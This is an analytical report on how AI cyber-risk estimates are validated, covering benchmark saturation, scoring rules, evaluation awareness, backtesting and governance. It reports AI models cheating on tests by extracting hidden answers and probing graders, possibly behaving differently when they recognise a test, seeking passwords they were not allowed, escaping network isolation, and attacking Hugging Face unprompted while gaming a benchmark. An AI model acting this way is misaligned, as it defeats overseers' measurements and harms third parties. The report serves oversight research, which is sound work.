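An estimate can be wrong because its indicators are misleading or because the reasoning from indicator to harm is mistaken. The cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues could be wrong in both ways. One of their two benchmarks stopped distinguishing between the best AI models about six months after the date of the scores they used, and they had not compared their estimates with records of real attacks when they published.

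### What saturation does to a mapping

Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks on which even the best models scored well below the maximum, but Cybench no longer meets that criterion. In October 2025, the best score available to them was 55%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved every Cybench task it was given in all ten trials. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, but it no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about frontier models.

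BountyBench is a less certain case. *BountyBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agents repaired 90% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and detected 12.5%, with up to three attempts at each. Repair was nearly saturated from the start, while detection was far from saturated. The models of 2026 are much stronger, but their performance can't be inferred from these scores.

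Murray and colleagues apparently used the detection score for their state of the art, since they credited OpenAI's agent with five of the 40 tasks, which matches its detection score of 12.5%. The best exploitation score was more than five times as high and would have put the AI of 2025 much higher on their scale. Detection is probably the better guide to attacks that start without a known flaw, but a criminal who already knows of one only needs to exploit it.

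Once models can solve the hardest task in a benchmark, a mapping from scores to probabilities gives them all the same estimate, however much their abilities differ. For ransomware against smaller firms, the most common LLM estimate for an AI that had saturated both benchmarks was $196 million a year. If BountyBench is now saturated too, that estimate applies equally to Mythos Preview and to any stronger model.

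Benchmark scores can obscure a large difference between models even before they reach the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer tests such as ExploitBench showed the gap, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

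A risk model cannot switch to a harder benchmark as easily as a leaderboard can, because experts estimated its probabilities for particular tasks and would have to repeat the work for new ones. Analysts could save some of this work by running older AI models on both benchmarks and matching their scores. But this links the benchmarks only over the range where both can still distinguish between models. Experts would still need to make new estimates for scores above that range.

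### An indicator with three values

A score also depends on what the testers count as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

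Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it had to pass. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
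| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each. Leaving out the cheating attempts produced the widest interval because it removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

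The scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with rival models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If a framework required stronger safeguards at 50 hours, Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. A developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the stronger safeguards applied.

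METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do useful research, since a model that steals the answer has not done the research. It makes less sense for measuring cyber risk. Finding a way to hidden source code is close to the ability that worries people, and the rule lowers a model's score for demonstrating it. Testers could instead report honest successes and successful cheats separately.

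METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, partly because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This was reasonable, but a threshold test is supposed to detect sudden departures from the long-term trend, and the trend itself is weak evidence against one.

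The testing budget has a similar effect. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the available computing power grew by a given factor, and AISI saw no plateau. Anthropic describes the results of outside cyber tests of Mythos Preview as a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

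A threshold such as "60% on Cybench" is incomplete without a computing budget, a number of attempts and a rule for handling cheating. Otherwise a company could stay below the threshold by ending the test early.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. The clues might be an artificial company name, a user who behaves oddly or a problem that is too tidy. The results become misleading if the model then fails on purpose or avoids misconduct that it would commit elsewhere.

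Running more tests of the same kind reduces random error, but it does not help if every test contains the same clue that it is a test. A model could behave well in a thousand such tests because it recognized the clue. Testers have to make the tests more realistic or compare the results with records of ordinary use.

METR saw Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment. It still found the model's open misconduct partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Recorded misconduct can therefore fall because models behave better or because monitors miss more of it. Developers could help distinguish these causes by planting known violations in their records and measuring how many the monitors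 catch.

Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour because they are too simple. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes acted recklessly in Anthropic's offices, for example by searching a computer's memory for passwords they were not supposed to have. Anthropic's automated behaviour tests had not shown how serious the problem was, because they could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which it occurred.

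Even an accurate propensity score can fall while the risk rises. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide who takes clients to more dangerous places than a novice would. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks where misbehaviour could do damage, the expected number of incidents rises fivefold.

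### Why outcomes cannot settle the matter

AI catastrophes have not happened, so nobody can compare a model of their risk with decades of records, as insurers can for floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that only such catastrophes could show that the model is accurate, yet its purpose is to prevent them.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help much in testing the estimates. Suppose two models give annual probabilities of catastrophe of 1% and 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so a quiet decade would hardly favour either. Rejecting the 1% estimate at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems it described would have disappeared long before then.

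There is more data on cyber losses, so analysts could try to backtest a risk model by giving it only the information available at some earlier date and comparing its prediction with what happened next. But participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. If two sources disagree by a factor of two about total ransomware losses, analysts cannot use them to confirm a prediction that AI raised losses by 30%. Public databases of software flaws also usually don't record whether attackers used AI, and victims often cannot tell.

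A backtest can also succeed by accident. A model that predicts twice as many successful attacks as occurred, but half the true cost per attack, will get the total loss right. It would still be a poor guide to whether to spend money on preventing attacks or on recovering from them. Checking each risk factor separately against records would reveal the error, if the records are detailed enough.

The baseline will also become harder to observe. Once most criminals use AI routinely, researchers will have no current attacks without AI to use as a comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to measure uplift by recruiting people for controlled studies.

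### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an analyst changes one input. In the earlier invented example, 12 criminal groups with AI each made six attempts a year and caused $166 million in expected damage. If the limit were $200 million, the AI model would pass. But if each successful attack cost $25 million instead of $20 million, expected damage would be $207 million and the model would fail. An analyst who could not rule out a 25% error in that input should not report a clear pass.

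The same analysis can show where errors are harmless. If the result hardly changes when an input varies across its whole plausible range, that input doesn't need further refinement. This didn't rule out refining any of the four risk factors in the ransomware model, since all of them contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

Analysts can also check whether rankings stay the same when they use different experts' estimates. Stable rankings help analysts choose priorities, but they are nearly useless for showing that a risk is below a limit. Suppose one risk model predicts that three safeguards would prevent $50 million, $20 million and $5 million of damage a year, and another predicts $500 million, $200 million and $50 million. A company could reasonably start with the first safeguard, but it still would not know whether all three together would bring the risk below its limit. Rankings can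 also be stable because every estimate shares the same mistake, which is a particular concern when LLMs supplied the estimates.

Jackson and colleagues think that testing single parts of a risk model is promising and that few researchers have explored it. An uplift study can do this. In the biology trial of 153 beginners, for example, the beginners performed worse and the AI helped them less than the median forecaster had predicted.

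This tested the forecasts fairly, because the forecasters gave their numbers before the result was known and the result could have contradicted them, but it covered only laboratory skill.

### Comparing several risk models

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should develop several risk models rather than seek one for every question. A model for judging whether a risk has crossed a limit should show clearly what happens near that limit. A model for choosing safeguards has to represent how each safeguard could work.

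Several models of the same risk can also form an ensemble. Weather forecasters combine predictions from different models and give more weight to those that have performed better, a method known as Bayesian model averaging:

combined probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is one model's prediction, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to one. Jackson and colleagues report that combining predictions this way has made weather forecasts better calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen closer to 30% of the time.

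AI risk models have no comparable record from which to calculate the weights, so analysts have to set them by judgement. Suppose three models give probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20% for exceeding a damage limit. With equal weights, the combined probability is 9%. If analysts trust the first model most and weight it at 80%, with 10% for each of the others, the combined probability is 4.1%. A company with a tolerance of 5% would fail with the equal weights but pass with the unequal ones.

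The disagreement between the three models may be more useful than their average. If the third gives 20% because it assumes attackers can change their methods, researchers know to study that assumption next. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models that all rely on Cybench and the same small group of experts are likely to agree whether or not they are right. Agreement can support the estimates if separate teams built the models from separate evidence.

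### What the intrusions of 2026 can and cannot show

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might be the kind of outcome that the field lacks. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model attacked the company while trying to game an indicator, a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

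Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to carry out the attack should have surprised nobody, because cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to it. This gives some support to using capability tests as an early warning. The support is limited because Epoch AI made the argument a day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, when it was easy to pick out the evidence that had pointed the right way. Ability also only partly explains the attack, since the models launched it without anyone asking them to.

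The nine cyber scenarios did not cover the incident, since they all assume human attackers. Some of the incident's steps, such as getting into a network, also appear in the scenarios, so it could still inform the estimates of whether an AI can complete them. It does not test the predicted number of criminal groups, their attempts or the losses they cause.

A single break-in is also a weak basis for estimating a rate. If one such break-in occurs in a year, and such events are independent, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about one in 40 years to between five and six a year. The top of that interval is about 220 times the bottom. With four incidents in a year, it would be about nine times the bottom. But the agents at Hugging Face worked together, so their actions count as one event rather than many separate trials. An analyst would also need to know how many similar tests had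 ended without a break-in, and what controls were in place during them.

Another objection, from an essay in Breakthrough Journal, is that every high-profile incident involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products, and the agents were poorly isolated, with impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

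Nobody should apply the failure rate of such a test to ordinary customers. However, Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and developers run such tests all the time. In September, another OpenAI model got past network isolation during training. Testing and training therefore need their own risk model, with their own counts of opportunities and failures. Developers could supply the data by publishing how long their agents had run under each set of controls, along with the incidents and near misses.

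### The dispute over false precision

Some critics think that probabilities are the wrong tool for the most serious risks. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET paper, distinguishes randomness from ignorance using the example of a die that is only partly visible. Probability works well for the roll of the die, but not for ignorance of what is on its sides. Lohn quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, as writing that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and replaced with uncertainty.

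Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The first part is the "belief" in a catastrophe. Its "plausibility" is everything except the certainty that it will not happen. Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
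|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The probability here is the first column divided by the sum of the first two, which gives 25% for both experts. Expert A claims to know a lot and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while Expert B knows almost nothing and bases the 25% on very little evidence. A regulator who heard only "25%" from both would miss this difference, which might determine whether to act now or pay for more research.

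One participant in the discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* extends the paper's argument, saying that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have to weigh many possible worlds that all fit the evidence so far. More calculation would make the reasoner's starting assumptions more exact but would not provide the data needed to choose between those worlds, so two careful people could disagree about the probability indefinitely.

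These objections are weaker for some risks than for others. Lohn accepts that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics and have steps that analysts can reason about, so probability is often suitable for them despite what remains unknown. An estimate of yearly losses from ransomware is therefore easier to defend than an estimate of the yearly chance of losing control of an AI system. Even for ransomware, a detailed model can mislead. Workshop participants feared that adding more steps than the data could support would give a false sense of accuracy.

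Proponents reply that numbers make disagreements visible and can be checked against events. Lohn's own paper cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a more worried group put it at 25%. If both groups had called the risk "serious but uncertain", readers would not have seen the 250-fold difference between their estimates.

Estimates of AI progress can become outdated within months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends.

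A warning without a probability is much harder to contradict. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* discusses one such warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could possibly take over much of the internet within six to 12 months through a network of hijacked computers. If this does not happen by September 2027, he will not have been wrong, because he called it only a possibility. One year without a takeover would not disprove a 5% forecast either, but people could score many such forecasts together to see whose were more accurate.

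According to the article, analysts should examine capability, likelihood and consequence separately, much as a risk model does, because the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. Its example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists showed by calculation that an atomic explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. AI risk calculations deserve less confidence, even when the arithmetic is as careful, because they rely on expert judgement, whereas the physicists could derive a limit from the laws of physics.

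A decision made without numerical estimates is still uncertain. In a comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander observes that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The objection that estimates are falsely precise applies most to a single figure given without a range or reasons, and least to an estimate of one step in a risk scenario, if a trial could soon test it. For catastrophes, giving a wide range and explaining what is unknown is more honest than giving a point estimate, although the range will often include the risk limit and so cannot show whether the risk exceeds it.

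### Why a release decision needs an upper bound

A risk model's total tends to be a lower bound because the model leaves out some scenarios. Incomplete capability tests can also make the estimate too low, because an AI model may be more capable with a larger budget or better tools.

The estimate may not be a lower bound, however, because assumptions such as unchanging defences could make the modelled losses too high. If these assumptions doubled the modelled losses and the omitted scenarios made up only a tenth of the true total, the model would still overestimate the risk. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to find ways to say whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

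A lower bound on risk can still help a company choose between safeguards for the attacks the estimate covers. But to justify a release, the company needs an upper bound on the total risk, including the scenarios the estimate left out.

Using a pessimistic value for every factor gives an upper bound, but multiplying those values compounds the pessimism. For ransomware against smaller firms with saturated AI, the upper ends of the LLM ranges were 64 groups, 712 attempts each and an 18% chance of success. At the baseline cost of about $0.8 million per success, they give a loss of $6.6 billion a year. The upper end of the simulated loss was $2.9 billion, because the factors are rarely all so high together. A regulator who used the larger figure might block models that were safe enough, and that figure would still exclude worms and attacks by AI agents acting alone.

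An analyst could get a better upper bound by ruling out whole groups of scenarios with one argument. If a model cannot perform a step that every route to a harm requires, the analyst need not list the routes. Rasmussen's team could reason this way about reactors because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt. Such arguments become harder to make about general-purpose AI as models become more capable. Chloé Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI want deterministic guarantees against the outcomes that society considers completely unacceptable, and probabilities for the rest.

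### Who should build, check and update the models?

The 22 experts at the workshop, whose findings Jackson and colleagues published in September 2026, regarded validation and updating as among the least developed parts of the field, but did not settle what standard of validation would be good enough. Several of the paper's authors, including Murray, Wisakanto and Jackson, designed the methods it discusses. This makes their admissions about the methods' weaknesses more convincing, but their preference for keeping several methods in use somewhat less convincing.

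Some participants wanted AI developers to produce at least the basic risk models, because developers know the most about their systems. Outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend the models using independent information. This would give regulators something concrete to question, but the evaluators would need enough access to find more than the developer chose to show them.

When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning and to information about internal incidents, in exchange for the right to review and approve METR's report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

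The workshop paper also recommends that no organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. The field is small enough for this overlap to be a practical problem. SaferAI, for example, assessed a framework it had helped to write. Jackson and colleagues suggest drawing evaluators from a pool, possibly at random, so that a developer cannot choose a friendly one.

Like Wisakanto and colleagues, workshop participants wanted a record of the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For the cyber models, the record might include the assumptions that Cybench still distinguishes between the best AI models and that all attackers are human. The first stopped being true in April 2026 and the second in July. A maintainer with this record could have identified the affected estimates immediately, whereas a yearly review might have left them in use for months. But participants also worried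 that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with new dangers.

Publishing a risk model in full could help attackers, because a good model shows which defences are weakest and which attack methods are most effective. Participants therefore supported tiered disclosure, in which the public might see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and numbers. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the public unable to check the numbers behind the findings.

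Some participants also saw a need for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together the results of many independent models. They acknowledged that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI panel would face similar pressure from developers and from countries competing to lead the industry.

Companies may also keep quiet about a danger if disclosing it could get them sued before they have a remedy. The workshop's proposals include legal protection for those who report risks in good faith, and a neutral organisation to collect the reports. NASA has run a confidential reporting system of this kind for aviation since 1976, set up because companies were reluctant to share safety data directly with their regulator. A similar system for AI could gradually provide the records of failures and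 near misses that backtests need.
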